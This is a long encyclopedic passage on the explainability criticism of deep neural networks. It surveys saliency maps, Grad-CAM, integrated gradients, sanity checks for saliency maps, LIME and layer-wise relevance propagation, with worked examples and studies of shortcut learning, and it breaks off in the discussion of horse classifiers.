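# The explainability criticism of deep learning, from image classifiers to BERT and GPT-3

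## What it means to call a neural network a black box

The explainability criticism of deep learning is the objection that deep neural networks reach accurate answers through calculations that not even their builders can follow. Deep neural networks are the programs behind most of today's image recognition, machine translation and chatbots. Critics have made this objection most strongly in medicine, lending and the courts, where people affected by a decision may want to know the reason for it.

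In the 1990s, Thrun noted in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* that critics had often faulted neural networks for being hard for humans to understand. This criticism gained force after 2012, when a deep network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and again with the large language models BERT (Google, 2018) and GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020).

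In this debate, a black box is a model whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose calculation they cannot follow. A model can be a black box even if nothing about it is hidden, as with BERT, whose parameters Google published in full. An explanation is an account for human readers of why a model gave a particular output or how it behaves in general.

### How a trained network computes

A neural network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or the income and debts of a loan applicant, and passes them through a series of layers, each made up of units. A deep network has many layers. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a separate weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes on the total, usually replacing a negative total with zero. With that replacement, a unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and a constant b has the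 output, or activation, max(0, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). The weights and constants are the network's parameters.

Nobody sets the parameters by hand. They start at random values, and training runs the network on examples with known answers, measures the error, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This repeats many thousands of times. The direction comes from the gradient, a set of numbers for how much the error would rise or fall if each parameter alone increased by a tiny amount. Many explanation methods do the same calculation for the network's output and its inputs, to find which pixel or which entry on a form would change the output most.

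Suppose a lender uses a network small enough to check by hand. It takes an applicant's income and debt, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A "surplus" unit computes income minus debt, and a "burden" unit computes debt minus 0.4. Each unit outputs zero if its result is negative. The score is three times the surplus minus twice the burden, and the lender approves any score above zero. An applicant with income 0.3 and debt 0.5 has a surplus of 0 and a burden of 0.1, so the score is −0.2 and the lender refuses. The gradient with respect to income is zero here, since a slightly higher income still leaves the surplus at zero. But with an income of 0.6 the same person would score 0.1 and get the loan, so someone who read only the gradient would wrongly conclude that income was irrelevant.

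With so few parameters, anyone can work out why the network refused. The 2012 ImageNet winner had about 60 million parameters and GPT-3 has 175 billion. Reading them at one per second would take almost two years and about 5,500 years respectively, and it wouldn't help much. Training doesn't supply names like "surplus" and "burden", which a person chose. It adjusts all the parameters together to reduce a single error figure, so nothing in the procedure gives each parameter a separate role. Something like "too much debt" may be spread across thousands of units that also contribute to other things. A list of the network's multiplications in order would be a complete and true explanation of why it refused, but it wouldn't be useful to anyone.

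### What language models add

BERT and GPT-3 apply the same arithmetic to text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors go through a transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that nearly all large language models have used since. Its distinctive operation is attention. For each token, the layer computes a weight for every token it may draw on, with the weights adding up to one, and blends information from those tokens in these proportions. In "the bank refused the loan because it had doubts", the vector for "it" may take in a lot of information from the vector for "bank". Each layer computes many such blends in parallel.

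Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the network adjusts its parameters to predict missing words (BERT) or the next word (GPT-3) across a huge body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on labelled examples of one task, such as a few thousand customer letters marked "complaint" or "not a complaint". In prompting, the user instead describes the task or shows a few examples in the input text, and the parameters don't change. A single pretrained model can therefore be used for tasks its builders never considered.

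### A program that could list its reasons

Some earlier programs could show how they reached their conclusions. MYCIN, developed by a group at Stanford in the 1970s, advised doctors on infectious diseases by applying if-then rules obtained from medical experts. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how a doctor could question the program. At one point MYCIN prompted the doctor to say whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. If the doctor typed WHY, the program printed the rule it was applying. The organism was already recorded as gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. If the infection also came from outside the hospital, there was strongly suggestive evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's certainty scale) that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria. Typing WHY again showed the larger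 goal that the rule served. Typing HOW showed the grounds for a single fact, which sometimes were only that the doctor had entered it earlier, for example in response to question 11.

MYCIN could explain its diagnosis in the same way. When asked how it had identified an organism as *E. coli*, it listed three rules by number, with the certainty rising from 0.47 to 0.55 to 0.74, and the doctor's earlier answer, which had put *E. coli* at 0.3. These were the rules the program had run, so the explanation had to match the calculation.

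*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective from the MYCIN group, concedes that the program's rules did not contain the medical mechanism that made them true. MYCIN could show that it had applied a rule but not why a doctor should believe the rule. This limit mattered most when the user was a student. Still, when the group later surveyed 200 physicians, good explanations ranked as the most important requirement for a program of this kind.

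A neural network has no explicit rules to print, so in the 1990s several researchers tried to extract rules from trained networks. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik (1995) queried a trained network and used its answers to build a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, that approximated its behaviour. There was soon enough such work for Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) to publish a survey. But the tree is a second model that imitates the network, so it lacks MYCIN's guarantee that the rules shown are the ones the system used.

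### Why people cannot see inside

The term "black box" covers several complaints, which call for different remedies. In a 2016 paper, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in algorithms. The first is secrecy, where a company or state hides its system to protect a trade secret or to stop people from gaming it. The second is lack of expertise, since most people cannot read code. The third is the scale and complexity of machine learning itself. Even for an expert with full access to the code, a calculation over thousands of variables does not match the way people reason.

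Disclosure deals with secrecy, and training or hired experts deal with a lack of expertise. Neither addresses the opacity that comes from a model's scale and complexity, which is the kind the criticism of deep learning is about. A model can be opaque for more than one of these reasons. Anyone can download BERT, but OpenAI never released GPT-3's parameters, so outsiders faced secrecy as well as complexity.

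### Transparent models and explanations after the fact

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguished two meanings of interpretability. A model may be transparent, meaning that people can understand how it works. Or it may stay opaque and come with a post-hoc explanation, which a separate procedure produces after training. Such an explanation might be a heat map over an image, a sentence of justification, or a list of similar past cases.

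Lipton further divides transparency into three kinds. A model is simulatable if a person could work through the whole calculation in reasonable time, as with the two-unit lender above. It is decomposable if each input and parameter has its own meaning. Its training is transparent if one can prove things about it, for instance that it always arrives at the same solution. By these criteria, simple models are not always more transparent than deep ones. A linear model, which just adds up weighted inputs, is easy to simulate with five inputs but impractical to simulate with fifty thousand, and Lipton argues that a compact neural network can be more transparent than an unwieldy decision tree. He also notes that humans are not transparent in any of these senses. People explain their decisions after the fact, and the process that produces the explanation may be separate from the one that produced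 the decision.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. A post-hoc explanation of a network can easily be one without the other. If a second network is trained to write justifications in the style of human ones, its explanations will be plausible, but there is no guarantee that they will be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that reads well but is unrelated to the model's calculation. This may be worse than having no explanation, because the judge will rely on it.

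Asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot test whether it is faithful to the model, because people who knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help people do their jobs without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with it because they would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, but none of the highlights would show how the model reached its answer. A more direct test is to delete the words that the explanation ranks highest and see whether the output changes, though this assumes that each word contributes separately, which is often untrue of a network. Since any explanation shorter than the full calculation leaves something out, Jacovi and Goldberg would rather ask how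 faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs, than treat faithfulness as all-or-nothing.

### One refusal, three audiences

How faithful an explanation must be, and to what, depends on who is asking. The refused applicant, with income 0.3 and debt 0.5, wants something to act on or dispute. "You would have got the loan with an income above 0.57, or with debts below 0.3" is enough, without mentioning units or weights. If the lender has the income wrong, this also shows the applicant that the mistake is worth contesting.

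The developer wants to know whether the model is picking up a quirk of the old loan records and whether it will still work next year. A sentence about one applicant barely helps with that, because the developer needs to know what the model relies on across many cases and where it fails. A regulator may need to judge the lender's conduct as a whole, for instance whether it refuses people from one ethnic group more often than others who are just as likely to repay. That pattern could be unlawful even if every individual explanation were accurate.

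These interests can also conflict, because the advice that most helps an applicant may make the score less useful to the lender. According to Lipton, the American credit-scoring company FICO has cited interpretability as a reason for using logistic regression, a simple weighted formula. But he adds that people who know what goes into a score can game it. For example, applicants can improve their debt ratio by asking for a higher credit limit while spending the same, even though this doesn't make them any more able to repay.

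### The criticism and the case of medicine

The strongest form of the criticism is that a network is chosen for its score on test data, which counts correct answers regardless of how the network got them. If it relied on a pattern that holds in the test data but not in the world, no one finds out until it fails in use. Meanwhile, someone who is denied a loan or jailed cannot contest the reason, because no one can state it. Post-hoc explanations do not clearly fix this, because an unfaithful explanation gives people unwarranted trust. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) finds few cases in which post-hoc methods have been consistently faithful, and cites theoretical work suggesting that consistent faithfulness may be impossible for scores of input importance. The conclusion, which the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued for, is that high-stakes decisions call for models people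 can understand from the start.

The standing objection comes from the philosopher Alex John London, who argued in 2019 that medicine has never met this standard and is right not to try. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and how lithium steadies mood is still uncertain. Persuasive explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a theory about how breast cancer recurs, until clinical trials showed the theory to be false. London holds that when causes are this poorly understood, careful testing is a better guide than a theory of mechanism, and that a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models leads to deaths. He would still confine each system to the specific task on which it has proved accurate, test it in trials against ordinary care, and keep auditing it afterwards.

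This is a strong reply where a trial is possible. It is weaker for loan decisions, because a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, and because a good average result doesn't show whether a particular applicant was treated correctly. Even in medicine, the argument may not apply to systems that act alone. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, finds the case against autonomous black boxes compelling but does not extend it to all medical AI that lacks explanations.

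*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* accepts that these explanations only approximate the model's reasoning, and argues that they can still make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. That may be true, but the system that highlighted punctuation marks would also pass a test based on the team's accuracy.

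## Image classifiers and saliency maps, 2010 to 2018

Accurate classifiers whose decisions came without explanations were already common before deep networks became the standard method for image recognition. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009, published in a journal in 2010), Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues observed that decision trees were the only method then in use that could show why a particular case was assigned to a particular class. Other techniques could rank the inputs by importance, but usually only for a whole dataset.

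"How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions" (2010) proposed explaining a classifier's decision on a single input x₀ by the gradient ∇p(x₀), where p(x) is the probability that an input x belongs to the positive class. The gradient is positive for features whose increase raises the probability and negative for those whose increase lowers it.

They tried this on a classifier that predicted whether a chemical compound causes mutations in DNA. The classifier was a Gaussian process, a statistical method rather than a neural network, and its inputs were the counts of 142 molecular fragments in each compound. Chemists already knew that ten of these fragments cause mutations and five counteract them. Across 4,512 test compounds, nine of the ten harmful fragments tended to have positive gradients, and all five protective ones had negative gradients. Epoxides, groups of atoms that make most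 molecules mutagenic, are harmless in steroids. The gradients for epoxides in steroids were just below zero, an exception that a single ranking for the whole dataset would have hidden.

Here the explanations could be checked against independent knowledge from chemistry. Image classifiers rarely allow such a comparison, so the later methods have been much harder to check. Baehrens and colleagues also recognised that their method explains nothing when the probability is the same everywhere around a case, because the gradient is then zero.

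### Covering part of the picture

In the yearly ImageNet contest, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. The deep network that won in 2012 had an error rate of 16.4%, against 26.1% for the runner-up. Zeiler and Fergus reported these figures in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) and complained that there was still little insight into how such networks worked or why they did so well. They found this deeply unsatisfactory from a scientific standpoint. It was also a practical problem, since people who don't know why a network works can only improve it by trial and error.

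The winner was a convolutional network, which slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. A filter's responses at every position form a feature map, a rough picture of where its pattern occurs. Later layers apply more filters to these maps, so they can respond to larger things such as a dog's face.

Zeiler and Fergus built a tool, the deconvolutional network, that traced a feature map's response back to the pixels that caused it. One map in the fifth layer responded strongly to photographs that seemed to have little in common, and the tracing showed that it was responding to the grass in the background. The tool also exposed flaws in the first two layers of the 2012 ImageNet winner. Zeiler and Fergus shrank the first-layer filters from 11 pixels across to 7 and moved them over the image in steps of 2 pixels instead of 4, and accuracy improved.

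To find out which parts of a photograph a decision depended on, they used a simpler procedure, occlusion. They covered a patch of the photograph with a grey square, ran the network again, and recorded how far the probability P of the correct class fell:

importance of a patch = P(photograph) − P(photograph with the patch covered)

Repeating this with the square in every position gives a saliency map, which shows which parts of the image mattered. The network still classified a photograph of a pomeranian with a ball as "pomeranian" for most positions of the square. When the square hid the dog's face but not the ball, the classification changed to "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in the fifth layer responded to lettering on the car, but the classification depended most on the wheel. A strong response inside the network therefore does not prove that the classification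 depends on it.

Occlusion is a real experiment on the network, but it is slow, since a grid of 50 by 50 positions takes 2,500 runs for a single photograph. A photograph with a grey square in it is also unlike anything in the training data, so the probability may fall because the picture looks strange rather than because the hidden part mattered.

### Gradient maps

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, needed only one pass backward through the network, from the score to the pixels. Their starting point was a simple model in which the score S of a class is a weighted sum of the pixels of an image I, plus a constant b. There the weights show directly how much each pixel counts. A deep network's score is far from a weighted sum in general, but close to one particular photograph I₀ a weighted sum approximates it:

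S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

The weights w are the gradient, as in the work of Baehrens and colleagues, which they credit. A colour photograph has three weights per pixel, one each for red, green and blue. The saliency map shows the largest of them, ignoring the sign:

M = max(|w_red|, |w_green|, |w_blue|)

Simonyan and colleagues expected the bright pixels to lie on the object, and to some extent they did. The team used the maps to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet localization contest, although they had trained their network only on category labels. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which was trained on marked object positions.

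Gradient maps of photographs tend to look speckled, and several researchers altered the calculation to get cleaner pictures. In 2014 Springenberg and colleagues introduced guided backpropagation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, explain how it treats units that replace negative values with zero. The ordinary gradient passes back through such a unit only if the unit was active for the photograph. Guided backpropagation also discards the gradient whenever it is negative. The pictures show fur and whiskers clearly, but, as Wang and colleagues note, they cannot show evidence against a class. The result is also no longer the gradient of the score, so the argument that justified Simonyan's map does not apply to it.

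### Grad-CAM

Guided backpropagation gave almost the same picture for a photograph of a dog and a cat, whether it was explaining the label "dog" or "cat". In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) wanted maps that differed between the two. They went back only as far as the last convolutional layer, rather than to the pixels. The feature maps in that layer respond to things like parts of objects but still keep the layout of the photograph.

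The method first works out how much each feature map matters to the class. If y is the score for "cat" and Aᵏ is the feature map numbered k, with Z positions in it, the weight of that map is the average gradient over all its positions:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

It then adds up the feature maps in these proportions and sets negative totals to zero, to keep only the evidence in favour of the class:

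L = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Suppose one feature map for pointed ears has weight 0.5 and another for floppy ears has weight −0.2. In a region where the pointed-ear map has a value of 4 and the floppy-ear map has a value of 1, the weighted sum is 1.8 and the region appears bright. In a region where the values are 0 and 3, the sum is −0.6 and the region appears dark.

In VGG-16, a widely used network of the time, the resulting map has only 14 by 14 cells, so stretching it over the photograph gives a blurred patch of colour. To restore the detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the stretched map pixel by pixel with the picture from guided backpropagation and called the product Guided Grad-CAM.

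Selvaraju and colleagues tested these maps on online workers, who saw only a map and had to identify which of two objects it was about. The workers were right 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% with guided backpropagation alone. Other workers compared maps from VGG-16 and from AlexNet, a less accurate network, in cases where both had given the right answer. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated VGG-16 more reliable by 1.27 points with Guided Grad-CAM and by 1.00 with guided backpropagation. To test faithfulness, the researchers compared how the maps ranked regions with how occlusion ranked them. The rank correlation was 0.25 for Grad-CAM, 0.26 for Guided Grad-CAM and 0.17 for guided backpropagation. A perfect match would score 1, so agreement was weak for all three.

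Selvaraju and colleagues got their most useful result from a network they had trained to tell doctors from nurses, using photographs from an image search. The heat maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. They checked the photographs and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. When they added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of photographs the same, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. The maps showed only that the face region mattered. The researchers had to suspect that the network was using gender, then confirm it by counting the photographs and retraining.

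### Integrated gradients

Deep networks also have the flat regions that troubled Baehrens and colleagues. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a minimal example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) means max(0, z). As x rises from 0 to 1, the output also rises from 0 to 1, then stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so a method that used the gradient alone would give x no credit, although the change from x = 0 to x = 2 is the only reason the output went from 0 to 1.

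In "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" (2017), Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan set out conditions that any attribution method should meet. An attribution method gives each part of the input a score for its share in the output. They doubted that experiments could identify a good method, because a strange-looking map may come from a bad method or from a faithful method applied to a bad network. One condition, sensitivity, requires that if an input differs from a neutral baseline in a single feature and the output differs too, that feature gets a nonzero score. Another, implementation invariance, requires that two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions, even if their internals differ. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both fail sensitivity.

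Their own method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline x′, such as a black image, and changes it evenly into the actual input x. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the total change in each feature:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the network's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, with a baseline of 0 and x = 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. The average gradient is 1/2 and x changes by 2, so x gets a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, software approximates the integral with a sum of gradients at 20 to 300 points.

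The attributions depend heavily on the baseline. The two-unit lender gave its refused applicant (income 0.3, debt 0.5) a score of −0.2. With an empty form as the baseline (income 0, debt 0), integrated gradients give debt a score of −0.2 and income a score of 0. With an ideal applicant as the baseline (income 1, debt 0), income gets −1.75 and debt −1.45. Both results satisfy completeness, since the applicant's score is 0.2 below that of the empty form and 3.2 below that of the ideal applicant. But only the comparison with the ideal applicant shows that low income contributed to the refusal. For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image, which contains no objects and usually gets a score near zero, but a loan form has no such obvious neutral value.

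The axioms leave other choices open too. One example is a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients give all the credit to the 1, because it alone limits the result. A method that averages over every order in which the two inputs could change splits the credit equally between them. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one of these answers seems somewhat subjective.

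Even so, the method helped the researchers find a real fault. In a network that predicted whether molecules would act on a given protein, several atoms in the same molecule got identical scores despite having different neighbours, because the network's design did not fully mix information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms. The researchers also stated that the method does not show how the inputs interact or what logic the network applies to them.

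### The sanity checks of 2018

By 2018 researchers had many saliency methods to choose from and often judged them by how convincing the pictures looked. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a requirement much weaker than full faithfulness: if a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when researchers destroy that learning.

Adebayo and colleagues' model-randomisation test replaces the network's parameters with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down to the input, and computes a new map after each step. A variant randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others unchanged. They ran the test on Inception v3, a large ImageNet network, in 17 steps, and on smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They compared each new map with the original by eye and with several similarity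 measures, including rank correlation.

For its data-randomisation test, "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" (2018) shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained a new network until it had memorised over 95% of the wrong labels. On new images, the network did no better than guessing. A map that looks the same for this network and for a properly trained one cannot reflect the real relation between images and labels. For example, if a method still gave the same maps after someone had randomly assigned diagnoses to CT scans, it would not explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

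Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. In the model-randomisation test, their maps hardly changed on any of the networks, even when every parameter was random. With shuffled labels, the guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat, but they still highlighted most of the digit and would have looked plausible.

Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After several steps of randomisation, the map still showed the outline of a bird, and its rank correlation with the original map stayed high if the signs of the values were ignored. With the signs included, the correlation dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The values had therefore changed, but a person looking at the map could easily have missed it.

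Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. The images were strikingly similar, especially for guided backpropagation and its variants. A very simple convolutional network shows how this can happen. Its gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. Inside an even patch of sky, the same units are active everywhere, so the gradient is uniform. At the edge of a wing, the pattern of active units changes, so the edge shows up in the map even if the filter is random. Viewers often expect the evidence to be at an object's edges, so they take the map as confirmation.

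These results cast doubt on the earlier tests with people. Workers had recognised the object best, and preferred the better network most clearly, when they used Guided Grad-CAM, which failed the sanity checks. Both findings can be true because VGG-16 and AlexNet differ in their design as well as in what they learned, and the difference in design could show up in the maps even if neither network had been trained.

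### Replies and later tests

The main reply, Yona and Greenfeld's *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), concerns the choice of images. A handwritten digit is usually the only thing in its picture. An untrained network may respond to the digit simply because nothing else is there, and the map for a trained network should highlight the digit too. The two maps would then match even if the saliency method were perfect. Many ImageNet photographs have the same problem because they show one object in the centre.

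They therefore designed tasks in which the correct map would differ from an untrained network's map. In one, the network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit had been deleted. In another, each picture joined two ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The trained network's maps highlighted the espresso, while the untrained network's maps covered both halves. Guided backpropagation passed these tests, as did the plain gradient.

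This shows that guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned, so the 2018 result does not apply to the method on every task. Yona and Greenfeld tested only these two methods and judged the differences by eye from example maps, though on tasks where they knew the right answer. The problem remains on ordinary digits. If a map would look the same for an untrained network, a user can learn nothing from it about the trained one, whatever the reason for the match. Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explanation must depend on the model, but they worry that the test, done carefully, may be too easy to pass to separate good methods from bad ones.

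A simpler explanation for the mixed result for integrated gradients is that the formula multiplies the averaged gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline. With a black baseline, that difference is the photograph itself, so even random gradients produce a map that looks like the photograph. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, removed the multiplication, and the maps looked random after a few steps of randomisation. Without the multiplication, however, the scores no longer add up to the change in output. With BERT, which they had fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative, the explanations changed under randomisation with or without the multiplication, because a word's score is a sum over the many numbers in its vector, which largely cancels the effect. A test result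 for images is therefore weak evidence of how the same method behaves on text.

Researchers still use the model-randomisation test in 2026, but more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats it only as a complementary diagnostic because of its known shortcomings. *Playing the network backward* (2026), which reran the test on 565 photographs, cites the shortcoming that some of the input's structure survives when randomisation starts from the top of the network, so similarity scores can stay deceptively high. The choice of similarity measure also matters. On two of the networks, the maps from LIME and KernelSHAP kept a similarity of about 0.86 in their outlines, although the ranking of the pixels changed a great deal. Both methods score whole patches of the photograph, and the outlines of those patches stay the same whatever the network has learned.

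A small test on a crop-disease classifier suggests that the results of saliency-map checks may not carry over from one setting to another. In 2018 SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of an image, had produced clearly different maps when the labels were shuffled. *FedXCrop* (2026) randomised only the final classification layer and found that SmoothGrad's maps still had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the originals, against 0.39 for Grad-CAM. SmoothGrad's correlation fell to around 0.3 only when the randomisation reached earlier layers. The test used only 40 images, but it is a reason to repeat the check on the network being explained.

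Passing the checks is also weak evidence that a map is correct. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls them necessary but not sufficient, and a method that returned new random noise every time would pass both. A full test would require knowing the correct map, and Wang and colleagues doubt that it can be found without further assumptions, because a single output can be divided among thousands of pixels in infinitely many ways. Deleting the highlighted pixels to see whether the output changes has the same problem as the grey square.

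One way around that problem is to replace a region with the matching region of a closely related real picture. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) used such image pairs to test heat maps for networks that detect AI-generated pictures. The maps did not beat a random baseline, but this result applies only to that task. Other researchers had already found several methods that beat a random baseline in comparable tests on ordinary photographs of objects.

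## Classifiers that were right for the wrong reason

A classifier can do well on test data by using a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training and test data but is unrelated to the task. Test scores usually don't reveal this, because the test examples come from the same collection as the training examples. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek and Müller, 2019) compares such classifiers to Clever Hans, a horse who, around 1900, seemed able to count. Hans was right about 90% of the time, but he got the answers from the questioner's reactions.

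Detecting shortcuts gave explanation methods a practical purpose. An explanation can expose a shortcut by pointing someone to a suspicious part of the input, even if it doesn't account for the whole calculation. That person can then change that part and see whether the model's answer changes.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME only requires running the model on new inputs, so unlike a gradient map, it works on any classifier, even one whose parameters are secret. It is based on the idea that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply near a single input, much as a short stretch of a curve is nearly straight.

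To explain why a model labelled a letter a complaint, LIME makes thousands of copies of the letter, each with a random selection of words deleted, and runs the model on every copy. It then fits a weighted sum of a few words to the results, giving more importance to copies that resemble the original letter. The weights are the explanation. If the probability of "complaint" tends to drop by 0.4 when "refund" is missing and stays the same when "Tuesday" is missing, "refund" gets a weight of about 0.4 and "Tuesday" is left out. For photographs, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words.

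The explanation ξ of a case x is the formula g that minimises a sum of two terms:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)]

Here f is the model, G is the family of simple formulas that LIME considers, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. L measures how badly g matches the model near x:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over the altered copies z, and z′ represents each copy as ones for the words present and zeros for those absent. The weight πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between copy and original grows, and σ sets how fast it shrinks. In their experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues capped the number of words at six or ten by making Ω infinite for any longer formula.

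"Why Should I Trust You?" tested LIME on classifiers that used at most ten words for any book or DVD review, so the words it should find were known. LIME found more than 90% of them on average. These classifiers were simple, however, and LIME has limits on others. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no patch of the picture explains the label, because the colour is everywhere. If a model doesn't behave even roughly like a weighted sum for inputs close to the one being explained, LIME's formula can't be faithful to it. LIME can at least measure how well its formula fits the altered copies of the input and report that to the user.

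### Newsgroups, wolves and huskies

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, using a standard collection from online discussion groups. It got 94.0% of the test posts right. But when they ran LIME on one post, the explanation listed words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

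They trained a second classifier on the same messages with many of these words removed. It scored only 88.6% on the original test, so anyone choosing by test score would have rejected it. To test both classifiers on other text, the researchers collected 819 web pages on each subject. The first classifier scored 57.3% on these pages, not far above the 50% it would get by guessing, and the second scored 69.0%.

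People recruited online, with no expertise in machine learning, then compared explanations from both classifiers and picked the one they thought would do better in the real world. They were good at this, even with a cruder method that deletes the most influential words one after another, although they did better with LIME. In another experiment, participants crossed out words that looked irrelevant, and the researchers retrained the classifier without them. After three rounds, totaling just under 11 minutes, the classifier did much better on the new web pages. The task suited the method, since most people can see that "Posting" is no evidence of atheism.

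The best-known test of LIME used photographs of wolves and huskies. Ribeiro and colleagues showed ten of a classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had all taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were right. The two mistakes were a husky on snow, labelled "wolf", and a wolf without snow, labelled "husky". Ten students trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and 12 mentioned that it might be using snow. After the students saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, 3 trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned snow.

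Ribeiro and colleagues made their wolf and husky classifier bad on purpose. They trained it on just 20 photographs, picked so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. It was also a simple classifier that took its inputs from an early layer of a deep network. Later writers have sometimes presented the result as a discovery about deep learning. Samek and Müller, for instance, write that current deep networks distinguish wolves from huskies mainly by snow. The experiment shows that explanations can help people notice a planted shortcut, but it does not measure how often real networks have one. No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some of the change in participants' answers may have come from the second look.

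### Horses with a copyright tag

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found shortcuts that nobody had planted. They used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a network's output score among the units in the last layer, then divides each unit's share among the units that feed into it, and so on back to the pixels. The share, or relevance, of unit i is

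Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

where zᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit i to unit j in the next layer, typically its activation times the weight between them. In the basic rule the relevances of the pixels add up to the output score. A gradient measures how the score would change if a pixel changed, while LRP is meant to show what the score consists of.

For example, an applicant to the two-unit lender with income 0.6 and debt 0.5 has a surplus of 0.1 and a burden of 0.1. The applicant gets the loan with a score of 0.1, of which 0.3 comes from the surplus and −0.2 from the burden. The surplus is 0.6 minus 0.5, so its 0.3 divides into 1.8 for income and −1.5 for debt. The burden's −0.2 goes entirely to debt, which brings the totals to 1.8 for income and −1.7 for debt. A common variant of the rule counts only positive contributions, and it assigns 0.1 to income and nothing to debt. Both results add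 up to 0.1, so requiring relevances to add up to the score is not enough to choose between the rules. Lapuschkin and colleagues used different rules for different models, and sometimes for different layers of the same model.

They compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a long-standing benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that summarises small patches of a picture statistically. The other was a deep network that they had fine-tuned after its training on ImageNet. The two were almost equally good at recognising horses, with an average precision of 80.5 out of 100 for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.6 for the deep network.

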